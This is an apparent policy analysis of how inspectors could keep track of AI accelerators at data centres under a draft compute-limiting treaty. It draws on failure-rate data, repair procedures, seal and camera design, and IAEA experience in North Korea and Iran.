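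An airport-style X-ray scanner would show whether a bag contained circuit boards. That would be enough to check a lunch box, but a data centre also sends out faulty network cards, drives and ordinary servers, which contain circuit boards too, so inspectors would have to open some of those boxes. They would also have to identify every tray and check it against the register, or about 70 trays a day if each repair brought in one tray and sent out another.

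The missile inspectors only had to check what left the factory, but chip inspectors would also have to check what arrives, since replicas and smuggled accelerators would come in through the same gate.

Thirty people working 40 hours a week can keep about seven on duty at all times, though the 30 Americans at Votkinsk under START included interpreters and maintenance staff. Seven could probably cope with the trays and deliveries. Searching several hundred workers at the end of a shift would be harder, although the operator could help by keeping tools inside and providing lockers outside for workers' bags.

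Fire exits would be good places for seals because people rarely use them. Inspectors would also have to block or monitor air ducts and cable tunnels wide enough for an accelerator. START's rule on aircraft would need to cover drones.

Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of perimeter and gate monitoring as highly feasible within two years. They think a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. That seems reasonable for the fence, but existing security is meant to protect the operator from theft, and here the operator may be the one removing chips. The guards' supervisor could order them to let a van through, so the inspectorate would need its own people or equipment at every exit.

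A chip factory may be the closest match to Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, resident inspectors and stock audits there as well. Gate checks at the few plants that make the most advanced chips would help with new chips but not with the millions already in use.

### Cameras at every rack or strict control at the exits?

The inspectorate could put one camera at the front and one at the back of every rack, instead of two in each aisle. The table compares both arrangements with strict control at the exits, again assuming a picture every 30 seconds.

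| | Cameras at every rack | Cameras in the aisles | Strict control at the exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 2,800 cameras | About 140 cameras | Scanners and inspectors at each exit |
| Pictures a day | 8 million | 400,000 | Few |
| Someone takes a tray out of a rack | They show which tray | They show which rack, and usually which tray | Inspectors know only when it reaches an exit |
| Someone installs a replica | They show a tray going in, but not that it is fake | The same | Inspectors can catch it on arrival if they test it |
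| Someone moves chips to another room on the site | They show the chips leaving the row | The same | Inspectors miss it |
| Someone connects two racks with a new cable | They probably show the work | They may show the work | Inspectors miss it |

Cameras at every rack don't seem worth the trouble. The site would need more than twice as many as the IAEA had worldwide in 2021, mainly to show more clearly which tray a technician touched. Moving each repaired tray past a fixed camera at the end of the row would provide much of the same information.

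Exit control reveals little about the operator's work, because inspectors don't have to enter the hall. But an operator could move a hundred trays to a basement inside the same fence and run them there without taking them through the gate. Drawing the perimeter tightly around the hall would reduce this risk, but it would also put the spares room and workshops outside, so more trays would have to pass the inspectors.

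The choice between cameras and gate checks also depends on the size of the site, because larger sites need more cameras, while gate checks require staff at every site, however small. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents fits into six NVL72 racks, which a few cameras could cover, and a gate team of 30 would be far too large for it. The same team is easier to justify at a site with 1,400 racks. Moving small clusters into larger facilities, as the draft treaty requires, would therefore make gate checks more practical.

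At a large site, electronic seals on the racks, cameras in the aisles and inspectors at the exits would work well together. Each repair would leave records that software could compare. The seal would record when the rack opened, the cameras would show one tray leaving the row, and inspectors would identify the tray at the spares room or the gate. If a tray left its row and didn't reach either place within an hour, someone could search for it the same day.

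## How can failed chips be replaced without losing track of them?

When a tray leaves a row, it will usually be because something in it has broken. Repairs have to stay quick, or operators will resist the monitoring, but every repair is a chance to swap a working accelerator for a dummy. Inspectors' workload depends on how often accelerators fail badly enough that a technician has to remove them.

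### How often accelerators fail

Operators publish figures on how often failures interrupt training, because one bad server can stop thousands of others, but they don't seem to publish how many chips they replace. The newest record from a very large cluster is Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). It reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, for clusters of 100,000 GPUs. These figures don't quite match, because with eight GPUs per server, the first rate would mean only 29 interruptions a day at 100,000 GPUs.

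A much smaller cluster had a similar rate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators, which would be about 61 a day for 100,000 accelerators. People usually quote an older record from 2024, when Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Tom's Hardware calculated that if all 220 faults in the GPUs and their memory counted as failed chips, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year.

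After most interruptions, the chip stays in the building. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, separate failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. They cite two studies with very different estimates of the first group's share, 23 per cent and 73 per cent. A reset also leaves the chip in place. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures came with an error code from the GPU's driver. The remedy was to restart the program for two of them and to reset the GPU or reboot the server for the other eight.

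| Fault | Usual remedy | Effect on custody |
|---|---|---|
| Program crash or contained memory error | Restart the program | No seal opened |
| Accelerator stops responding | Reset it or reboot the server | No seal opened |
| Faulty cable or switch tray | Replace that part | Rack opened, no accelerator leaves |
| Faulty network card or drive in a compute tray | Take out the tray and replace the part | Rack and tray opened, all accelerators should return |
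| Faulty accelerator or accelerator memory | Replace the accelerator or the tray | Accelerators leave and others arrive |

A high rate of automatic recovery can hide how many machines still need attention. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on about 10,500 accelerators in which software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. But software often does this by moving the work to healthy machines, while the broken machine still waits for a reboot or for the vendor.

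Operators also set aside some machines that are not broken. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing machines from the job fixed 33 per cent of failures in 19 large training runs. In one case the software removed six machines, and several days of tests showed that only two were defective. An inspectorate should therefore ask for such tests before anyone opens a rack, because otherwise inspectors could check three times as many trays as necessary.

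A chip that stops responding isn't necessarily missing. On Delta, an American research supercomputer, staff reset a whole server to fix one GPU. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that this can take up to 48 hours, including the wait for other users' jobs to finish. During that time, an intact seal may be the only evidence that the GPUs are still there.

Any replacement rate based on this evidence is a guess. GPU and GPU-memory faults caused 31 per cent of the interruptions in Meta's newer record. If each had led to replacing one accelerator, Meta would have replaced 3 per cent of its accelerators a year at the lower of its two failure rates and 9 per cent at the higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. If IBM was counting servers with eight accelerators, and each failure led to replacing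 one of them, it would have replaced 3 to 7.5 per cent of its accelerators a year. Assuming 5 per cent a year looks reasonable, but that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Fourteen replacements a day

At a replacement rate of 5 per cent a year, a site with 100,000 accelerators replaces 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. The 35 tray repairs a day assumed earlier for a site this size also include trays with working accelerators but a failed network card or drive.

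The table shows the work at three replacement rates. It assumes one seal on each rack's doors, another on each tray's lid, and a third that fixes the rack to the floor. A technician opens the rack and tray seals to replace one accelerator, only the rack seal to swap a whole tray, and only the floor seal to swap a whole rack. An inspector spends ten minutes on each opened seal and five on each accelerator checked. The inspector checks five accelerators for a single replacement (the failed one, and the four in the tray afterwards), eight for a tray swap and 144 for a rack swap.

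| Technicians remove | Seals opened a day at 2% | At 5% | At 10% | Inspector hours a day at 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 11 | 27 | 55 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| One tray | 5 | 14 | 27 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| One rack | 5 | 14 | 27 | 67 | 167 | 333 |

Eleven hours of work a day, seven days a week, would occupy two full-time inspectors. Handling all 35 daily tray repairs the same way would take about five. Either number is modest for a site that costs billions of dollars. But replacing 5 per cent of the accelerators individually each year would mean opening 10,000 seals at one site, about half of the 19,662 that the IAEA detached and checked worldwide in 2009.

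Swapping trays postpones some of the work. Unless the old tray goes straight back to the manufacturer, someone has to open it in a workshop and replace the failed accelerator. Checking and resealing the tray there would take another half hour per tray, or seven hours a day in total at a 5 per cent failure rate.

An operator would have no good reason to replace all 72 accelerators in a rack because one had failed, so the bottom row mainly shows the effect of checking too much. If the tray seals stayed intact, inspectors could check 36 seals at a minute each instead of testing 144 accelerators, which would cut their time on a rack swap from 12 hours to about 46 minutes.

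Failures average 14 a day, but the number varies from day to day. If failures are independent of one another, inspectors would have to handle more than 23 on only about one day in a hundred. Sometimes they won't be independent, as when Reflection AI had several power events that made its entire fleet unusable at once.

### A procedure for swapping a tray

No inspectorate has used the full procedure below. Parts of it come from nuclear safeguards and missile treaties, and the rest is invented for this example.

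| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | The operator reports the fault, the rack and the tray a day ahead | Missile factories gave notice under START; the one-day period is invented |
| 2. Recorded opening | The technician opens the rack's electronic seal, which logs the time and triggers a camera | IAEA practice |
| 3. Identity check of the old tray | Its working accelerators sign a random number before the technician switches it off; a fixed reader then checks its label, seal and weight | Identifying items is nuclear practice; these tests are invented |
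| 4. Identity check of the spare | The reader checks the seal from the spares store; once the tray is running, its accelerators sign a random number and do a test job | The same |
| 5. Resealing | The technician closes the rack's seal in view of the camera, and the inspectorate updates the register | IAEA practice for electronic seals; the register is in the draft treaty |
| 6. Quarantine | The old tray waits under seal in a locked room with a camera, and its accelerators all still count as working | The counting rule is in the draft treaty; the room is invented |
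| 7. Departure | The tray travels in a sealed container to a named receiver, or inspectors watch its destruction | Sealed shipment is nuclear practice; the draft treaty requires certified destruction |

The test job in step 4 need not delay the operator much, because operators already test repaired machines. At Reflection AI, every server that returns from repair must pass a 2- to 2.5-hour test that stresses the accelerators, the processor and the connections. The inspectorate could choose some of the test's inputs and receive the results directly. It would still need to isolate the tray from other networks during its part of the test.

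Lablup reports that after one hardware replacement nobody renewed the software licences for the new GPUs, so the servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and attempts to restart the training job failed for hours. An inspectorate could deliberately use the same mechanism to let only registered accelerators join. But the register would then have to be updated quickly, because with 14 replacements a day, weekly updates would become the operator's main cause of downtime.

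The draft treaty's 14 days' notice for moving chips would be too long for repairs. At 14 failures a day, about 190 trays would be idle at any time, or 0.8 per cent of the site. One day's notice would reduce that to about 14 trays. Most operators could cover that loss, because they keep spare machines running. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* says experienced providers hold 2 to 6 per cent of their servers ready to take over from failed ones.

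Better forecasts probably won't give much more notice of failures. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, found the exact timing of major GPU failures inherently hard to predict. They had more success ranking servers by risk, with 64 per cent of later failures occurring in the riskiest 5 per cent of servers. Inspectors could use such a ranking to decide where to put a better camera. They could also look more closely at a site that reports many failures in servers with clean records. However, about a third of genuine failures would occur outside the riskiest group, and the operator supplies the data behind the ranking.

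### Counting fuel while the reactor runs

Most reactors shut down for refuelling, which gives inspectors a chance to look inside, but Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running. Machines push fresh fuel bundles into the core and take out used ones, and inspectors can't reach the bundles until they arrive in the storage pool. From the late 1970s onwards, the designers therefore built the counting into the plant. Whitlock (2024) explains in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* that monitors detect fuel leaving the core and bundle counters track it on the way to the pool. This lets the inspectorate maintain continuity of knowledge without stopping the reactor or handling the fuel.

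A data hall could have a similar counting point at the end of each row, using the reader from the procedure above. Every tray entering or leaving the row would have to pass it. The inspectorate could then compare its readings with the seal logs and camera pictures.

Trays are harder to track than used fuel. A used fuel bundle emits strong radiation that the operator can't turn off, while a tray without power emits nothing, and a dummy can have the right weight. Fuel also moves in only one direction, but trays come back from the workshop with different accelerators inside, so the reader has to identify each tray as well as count it. Most of that identification comes from the signed replies and the test job.

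Whitlock's main advice is to plan for safeguards early. Brackets, cable openings and sealing points cost little to include in a plant's design but a lot to add once it is built. Nvidia and its competitors redesign their racks every year or two, so they could add a proper sealing point to the next model fairly soon, though adding one to existing racks would be awkward. Early planning also makes workers less likely to accidentally block a camera or damage a seal, which the inspectorate would then have to investigate.

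### Could operators apply the seals themselves?

The procedure lets the operator's technicians open and close the rack seals, because an inspector can't stand beside every technician. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem in Sweden, which plans to bury its spent fuel in a deep repository. Workers would seal transport casks at an encapsulation plant, and others would check and remove the seals at the repository, about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a Sandia National Laboratories study, calls having inspectors do all of this an onerous burden.

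According to the study, the IAEA currently lets operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both. An inspector therefore has to be present at one end of the journey or the other, and permanently so if a cask travels every day. The study explores seals that operators could both apply and remove with the IAEA's approval.

The rule is probably meant to ensure that someone independent sees each seal while it is closed. If the operator both attaches and removes seals, a worker could seal an empty cask and remove the seal later without an inspector ever having looked. The rule is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's electronic seals, which operators can both detach and reattach, although inspectors can check the seals' logs afterwards.

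Chips are easier to track than the Swedish casks in one respect, because an inspector who doubts a tray swap can test the tray later, while nobody can verify the fuel again once it is underground. The inspectorate could therefore accept operator-applied seals for routine swaps and save its own inspectors for the steps that nobody can reverse, which for chips are destruction and, to a lesser extent, shipment abroad.

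Random follow-up visits alone would not be enough. Suppose inspectors re-examine a random tenth of the 5,000 replacements a year, about ten a week, and never miss a fake. They would have a 90 per cent chance of catching an operator who used 22 repairs to steal trays. But two trays are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit, and inspectors would have only a 19 per cent chance of catching an operator who stole just two. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would have to re-examine 68 per cent of all replacements, and there would be little point in letting the operator do the sealing.

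Independent evidence about every swap would make theft much easier to detect. If a review of the camera pictures and test results caught half of all false swaps, independently of the visits, the chance of catching a two-tray theft would rise from 19 to 80 per cent. The evidence has to come from the inspectorate's own equipment. The operator's repair tickets are useful for comparison, but a cheating operator would write those too. A picture should show the seal going onto the right rack, the seal should sign its own log, and the accelerators should send their test answers over a connection that the operator can't alter. The IAEA likewise requires all equipment that works without an inspector present to be highly reliable and to provide proof of where its data came from.

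With that evidence, operator-applied seals seem workable for repairs inside the hall. Inspectors would spend perhaps five minutes reviewing each swap and 50 minutes on each one they re-examine. If they re-examine a tenth of the swaps, this would take a little over two hours a day instead of 11. They should choose those swaps only after the technician has finished, so that nobody knows in advance which repairs will be re-examined.

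### Leaks and other emergencies

Nobody can give a day's notice of a coolant leak, so the technician should be able to open the rack immediately and report the opening afterwards. The draft treaty already allows later reporting when chips have to move in an emergency.

The exception can be narrow, because a leak rarely justifies taking anything out of the building. RDP, a server vendor, says that trays in modern racks connect to the coolant through quick-disconnect fittings, so removing one doesn't drain the whole loop. A technician can pull out the leaking tray and leave it in the aisle in front of a camera until the reader has checked it. RDP also recommends checking for leaks after every intervention, so someone has to return to the rack anyway, and an inspector could go with them.

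If the other 17 tray seals are intact, the inspector needs about 45 minutes to check them, test the replacement tray and reseal the rack. If water has damaged the tray seals, the inspector has to test all 72 accelerators, which takes six hours. Waterproof seals would therefore be worth buying.

An operator could abuse the exception by declaring many small emergencies. If emergencies account for 2 per cent of repairs at most sites, a site with 5,000 repairs a year should have about 100, and inspectors should visit if it reports 300. Comparing rates would not expose someone who needed only one false emergency to remove two trays, so the camera and the reader have to work as well during an emergency as at other times.

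### The spares store

A thief would probably rather steal from the spares store than from the data hall, because the spares are working accelerators that are already out of their racks, and taking one doesn't interrupt a training job.

Operators have good reasons to keep many spare trays. RDP warns that a four-hour repair can become a two-week outage if the replacement tray has to clear customs. Waiting for an inspectorate to approve each shipment could cause similar delays, so strict transport controls would encourage operators to store more spares. To cover two weeks at 14 failures a day, with a margin for extra failures, the site would need about 225 trays, which hold 900 accelerators. Even if each accelerator were no faster than an H100, together they could reach the draft treaty's forbidden level in 13 days.

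Most of the store can be sealed storage, which suits chips without power. Inspectors would test the trays on arrival and put them in sealed cabinets, and the operator would open one cabinet at a time. With 15 trays in each cabinet, the operator would open about one a day, and inspectors would only need to look at the seals on the other 14 cabinets.

The inspectorate would also need to judge how many spares are reasonable. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance sizes its pool of standby machines by estimating the daily failure rate from past records, calculating how many machines are likely to fail at the same time, and keeping enough to cover 99 per cent of cases. An inspectorate could make the same calculation for each site and ask the operator to justify any spares above that number.

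### Returns and destruction

Some broken hardware has to go back to the manufacturer, which may want to find out what went wrong before paying a warranty claim. Club386's *Nvidia GPU warranty claims rise sharply, costing the company $894M in 2025* reports that claims rose from 0.17 to 0.90 per cent of Nvidia's sales during the year. These figures are shares of money, not of chips, so they are a poor measure of the failure rate, but they suggest that more hardware is going back to the manufacturer.

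If the site returned whole trays, three working accelerators would travel with each dead one. At 14 returns a day, about 41 working accelerators would leave the site daily, and if the journey took two weeks, nearly 600 would be in transit at any time. Where the design allows it, replacing the dead accelerator in an on-site workshop and returning only the dead one would be much safer. In either case, the shipment should stay on the register until the factory confirms that it has arrived with the seal intact. If the manufacturer repairs an accelerator and sells it to another site, it has to be added to that site's register before it leaves the factory.

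A rejected accelerator may also still work. In Meta's record, 37 interruptions came from wrong or invalid numbers, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes "lemon" servers, which repeatedly make jobs fail even though health checks find nothing wrong. The operator of a huge training run can't tolerate such a machine, but someone with a small secret cluster might want it. This is another argument for the draft treaty's strict rule on broken chips.

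Inspectors need to check an accelerator's identity most carefully before it is destroyed, because nobody can test the remains. A dead accelerator can't sign a random number, so it is easier to fake than a working one. Suppose a fifth of failed accelerators are too damaged to sign, which is 1,000 a year at this site. If inspectors accepted these by appearance alone, an operator could shred 1,000 dummies a year and keep the real accelerators.

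The inspectorate could identify accelerators by their surface marks, much as nuclear inspectors map the scratches and pits in a weld. It would photograph each chip's surface under magnification when the chip is first registered, then compare the surface with that photograph before the chip is shredded. Nobody seems to have tried this on large numbers of accelerators, and a cold plate pressed against the chip for three years might change the surface.

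The inspectorate also has to define when a destroyed chip no longer counts as a chip. Nuclear safeguards have a comparable threshold. Whitlock gives the example of a fuel plant whose demolition waste still contained too much uranium for safeguards on it to end. The operator changed the process to lower the concentration, the IAEA verified the result, and safeguards on the waste ended. For AI chips, the threshold could be a maximum fragment size for the processor and its memory, small enough that nobody could salvage a working part.

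### Replacing a whole generation

Repairs may account for fewer chip removals than upgrades do. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst named Brightman calculated that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work with the same electricity. An operator who replaced every chip after three years would remove 91 accelerators from the example site each day, over six times as many as would fail. Some operators keep their chips much longer. Goedecke, a blogger who doubts that AI chips wear out so quickly, notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

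An upgrade is easier to monitor than the same number of repairs. The operator can schedule it months ahead and replace complete racks, about nine a week over three years. The old racks leave with their tray seals intact, so inspectors mostly just check the seals. They have to test new accelerators once in any case. With the times assumed above, this work would take about 60 hours a week.

The first months after an upgrade could be much worse. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators, each followed by several steps to get the server working again. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the daily hardware failure rate on one cluster of several thousand GPUs fell from an initial 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent after engineers had dealt with the recurring faults. If those were percentages of servers and each tray counted as one server, the example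 site would have about 500 failures a day at the start and 25 later. Most would not need a replacement, but a five-person inspectorate could not keep up with even a tenth of the early failures on top of its normal work. It would make sense to upgrade a few rows at a time and wait for their failure rate to fall before upgrading more.

Old racks need as much attention as new ones. An H100 that no longer earns enough to cover its electricity still performs as many operations per second as it did when new. If the computation needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, one accelerator retired after three years can do work that would have taken 27 when it was new. Inspectors should therefore keep retired accelerators under seal until they have watched their destruction, even though the operator may regard them as scrap.

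## What happens when the record of custody breaks?

Sooner or later, a camera will lose power, a technician will cut the wrong wire, or a government will refuse to let inspectors in. The inspectorate then loses continuity of knowledge for some or all of the chips, and must work out what it still knows and how to recover what it has lost.

### From a fault to a re-verification

According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, when a verification fails, IAEA staff confirm the result, review the reasons for it and ask the state to correct the problem. Where necessary, they also assess how much the failure weakens the agency's conclusions about the state.

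When a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors first need to establish when the gap began, when it ended and which other instruments were working at the time. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, by Bean, Blair and Pickett, describes inspectors' confidence as highest just after a check and falling over time. A successful check restores it, and an equipment failure lowers it abruptly. Below some level, which the paper doesn't specify, inspectors can no longer rely on the old result and must verify the items again in full.

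How much a gap matters depends on what someone could do during it. Bean and colleagues recommend at least two checks in the time a diversion would take, much like the two pictures of a tray removal. In their example, an operator would need twelve months to divert a significant quantity of fresh low-enriched fuel, so a check every six months is enough. A one-hour gap in that store would hardly matter. But in a data hall, if removing a tray takes three minutes, one team could remove 20 trays containing 80 accelerators in an hour.

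### Two measures that don't fail together

Dual containment and surveillance means covering the same items with two measures that cannot fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. If a rack's seal record and camera record each fail in 1 per cent of weeks, independently of each other, both fail in the same week 0.01 per cent of the time. At the example site with 1,400 racks, inspectors relying on one measure would lose the record for 14 racks a week. Inspectors using both would lose both records for about seven racks a year.

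A shared power supply or network connection can remove most of this benefit. If a single fault stops both measures in a fraction *s* of weeks, and each still fails in 1 per cent of weeks overall, then:

chance that both fail ≈ *s* + (0.01 − *s*)²

| Weeks with a shared fault | Weeks in which both measures fail | Times a year that a rack loses both records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 79 |
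| 0.5% | 0.5% | about 370 |
| 1% | 1% | about 730 |

In the last row, the second measure adds nothing. A shared fault would also tend to affect the whole site at once. At a weekly rate of 0.5 per cent, every rack would lose both records in the same week about once every four years, and inspectors would have to re-verify 100,800 accelerators.

These figures are for accidental faults, but the operator controls the building's power and network and could choose when they fail. Batteries in the seals and cameras protect against a power cut. A network failure should only delay the record if each device stores its data until the connection returns. Other shared causes of failure, such as one contractor servicing both systems, are harder to prevent by design.

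Bean and colleagues quote an IAEA rule that the result from a dual system is acceptable only if both devices worked as specified, their data confirm the operator's declarations, and neither shows signs of tampering. They take this to mean that a single failure removes all confidence, and they propose a weighted average of the two measures instead. If inspectors had 95 per cent confidence in each measure and the camera failed, the average would fall to 47.5 per cent.

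The average has its own flaw, because two working measures at 95 per cent each still average 95 per cent, so the second adds nothing to the result. Bean and colleagues themselves call their formula a significant simplification. A graded approach still seems right for chips, because inspectors could use the surviving measure to decide how many accelerators to retest.

### North Korea

In December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The sealed material included about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and North Korea announced the following year that it had extracted their plutonium. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown.

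North Korea expelled inspectors again in 2009 and restarted its plutonium and enrichment work within a few years, according to Georgia Tech. Outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas and seismic readings. Georgia Tech adds that even if inspectors returned, they might not be able to determine what happened while they were gone.

Outsiders would have less evidence of hidden AI chips than of hidden nuclear activity. Satellites could still see a large data centre's cooling plant, but a few racks in an ordinary office building don't produce the gases or tremors that can reveal nuclear activity.

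### Iran

Iran's case developed more slowly. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Later that year Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board that the IAEA's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen much further. In the statement, which Crisis Group quotes, he blamed Iran's failure to respond to requests for access to the monitoring equipment. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras and other devices that the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

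They lost that access in June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this.

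The agency's goal is to detect a diversion of such material within a month. It told Iran on 30 July 2025 that verification was already overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). To restore its knowledge, the agency wanted a special report from Iran on the material and the damaged facilities, and then access to verify it. Grossi warned in September that inspections would not resume automatically (IAEA, 2025). The agency and Iran had just agreed on procedures in Cairo, and inspectors visited several undamaged facilities that autumn, but Iran terminated the Cairo agreement on 20 November.

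In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles carried, just as a camera can't show what is on a covered trolley. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June, the IAEA acknowledged in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

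Little had changed by late 2026. Over the summer the agency could not carry out any inspections in Iran, according to an EU statement. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September. According to the agency's November report, described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was threatening further attacks. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" for their return. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments complained to the board on 19 November that continuity of knowledge had been lost for a year and a half. By then the monthly check was about 16 months overdue.

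Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors would have no earlier inspection to compare it with. During the draft treaty's 120-day start-up period, many data centres would also be declared but not yet counted, so it would make sense to count the largest first.

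Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are more like AI chips than uranium is, because factories make them in large numbers and a state can store them anywhere. Inspectors have not had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and five years later the IAEA could provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran had. Counting those in declared plants would not reveal how many others the workshops had made. If inspectors lost access to a chip factory, a perfect count of the chips in every data centre would leave the same uncertainty.

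War damage would complicate a recount of chips too. An operator could claim that 500 missing accelerators had burned in a fire, and inspectors would have to search the wreckage for pieces they could identify. A state could also add broken accelerators to the wreckage to reach the claimed number.

### What a recount can't restore

If inspectors found and measured all of Iran's uranium, they would recover most of the knowledge they had lost, because they would notice if Iran had enriched the uranium further or used some of it. But an accelerator that has trained a forbidden model works exactly as it did before, and the operator can copy the model to another building in minutes.

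If an operator removed 1,000 H100s during a month without inspections, ran them elsewhere for all 30 days and put them back before the inspectors returned, the inspectors would recount the chips and find none missing. The operator would have gained 30,000 chip-days, enough for about 2.6 times the draft treaty's forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations.

If the inspectorate has also lost its means of monitoring what the chips compute, the operator could break the limit without moving any of them. Working together, the site's 100,800 accelerators could reach the forbidden level of computation in less than three hours, and in a month they could do about 260 times that much. A recount would establish where the chips are now, but inspectors would need separate evidence to work out what the chips had computed.

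The table compares three gaps at the example site. As before, it assumes that testing an accelerator takes five minutes and checking a seal takes one. It also assumes that each aisle lies between two rows of 20 racks.

| | One-hour camera outage in one aisle | Broken seal on one rack | A month without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could have happened | One team removed or replaced 20 trays | Someone replaced trays or added cables | Chips left, came back or changed places anywhere on the site |
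| What may have survived | Seals on 40 racks, gate records | 18 tray seals, camera pictures | Seals, stored pictures and the old register |
| Work if it survived | Check 40 seals, in about 40 minutes | Check 18 seals and reseal the rack, in about half an hour | Review the stored records, check every seal and test a sample |
| Work if it did not | Test 2,880 accelerators, in 240 hours | Test 72 accelerators, in six hours | Test 100,800 accelerators, in 8,400 hours |

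A camera outage would usually be a minor matter if the seals are electronic, because inspectors would check the seals' logs for any rack opened during the outage. They might also test a few trays at random, so that an operator who had found a way to fool the seals couldn't count on going undetected.

After finding the broken rack seal, inspectors should look at the camera images before they touch anything. If the images show that nobody went near the rack, the seal probably failed by itself, and checking the tray seals would be enough. If the camera wasn't working either, or the tray seals look doubtful, inspectors should test all 72 accelerators. In either case, they need to compare the cables with the declared connections, because tray seals don't protect the cables.

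A month without access is less serious if the equipment kept recording and the operator could not alter the data, because inspectors would still get the record later. But a state can also withhold the equipment, as Iran did in 2021.

If no trustworthy record survives, 30 inspectors working 40 hours a week would need seven weeks to test every accelerator. They would have to seal each rack as soon as they had tested it. Otherwise, the operator could move tested trays into racks the inspectors had not yet reached, and those trays would be counted twice. The inspectors would also have to watch other sites to make sure the operator did not borrow chips from them. Untested racks should stay switched off until they are tested, because seven weeks is long enough for another forbidden training run. Keeping them off would also give the operator a strong reason to let the inspectors work quickly.

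### Telling a malfunction from cheating

Most gaps will be small and have ordinary explanations, but there will be a lot of them. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm probability that inspectors might accept when testing for missing nuclear material. If each of 1,400 rack seals had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at a monthly check, inspectors would face an average of 14 false alarms a month. Electronic seals that reported daily at the same error rate would produce about 5,100 a year. Reducing that to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 500,000 reports.

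Inspectors could respond only when both the seal and the camera raise an alarm. If the two are independent, this would cut false alarms from 14 a month to about one every seven months. But if each measure detects 90 per cent of illicit openings, requiring both would reduce detection to 81 per cent. Responding to either alarm would raise detection to 99 per cent and almost double the false alarms.

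It would be better to respond both to an alarm from the seal alone and to an alarm from the seal and camera together, but differently. If someone illicitly opened one rack in 10,000 each month, fewer than 1 per cent of seal alarms would be real, so a single alarm would justify a quick check but not an accusation. If the seal and the camera both raised an alarm for the same rack, the chance that it was real would rise to about 45 per cent, which would justify testing the whole rack that day. This calculation assumes that the two devices don't share a fault. A power surge that set off both would look like strong evidence of an intruder.

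To find the cause, inspectors can compare the fault with what is normal for that device. Heat damage should be more common near the exhaust side of the racks, and a bad batch of seals should fail at several sites, including those in rival states. Failures only at one site, during night shifts or just before trays leave for repair are more suspicious. A laboratory can examine the seal for tool marks. Reporting the fault before inspectors find it also counts in the operator's favour.

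With many sites, unusual patterns will still turn up by chance. If camera failures at a site are independent and average one a month, five or more in a month should happen about once in 23 years. Across 100 such sites, it should happen four or five times a year. Inspectors should therefore treat a cluster of failures as a reason to look harder at that site, but they would need more evidence before accusing anyone.

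### Agreeing in advance how to investigate

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A technical mismatch might come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a computer's memory, or software that handled an unusual case incorrectly, and the data doesn't show which. Cheats have less to fear from detection if they know they can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspectorate treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous signs.

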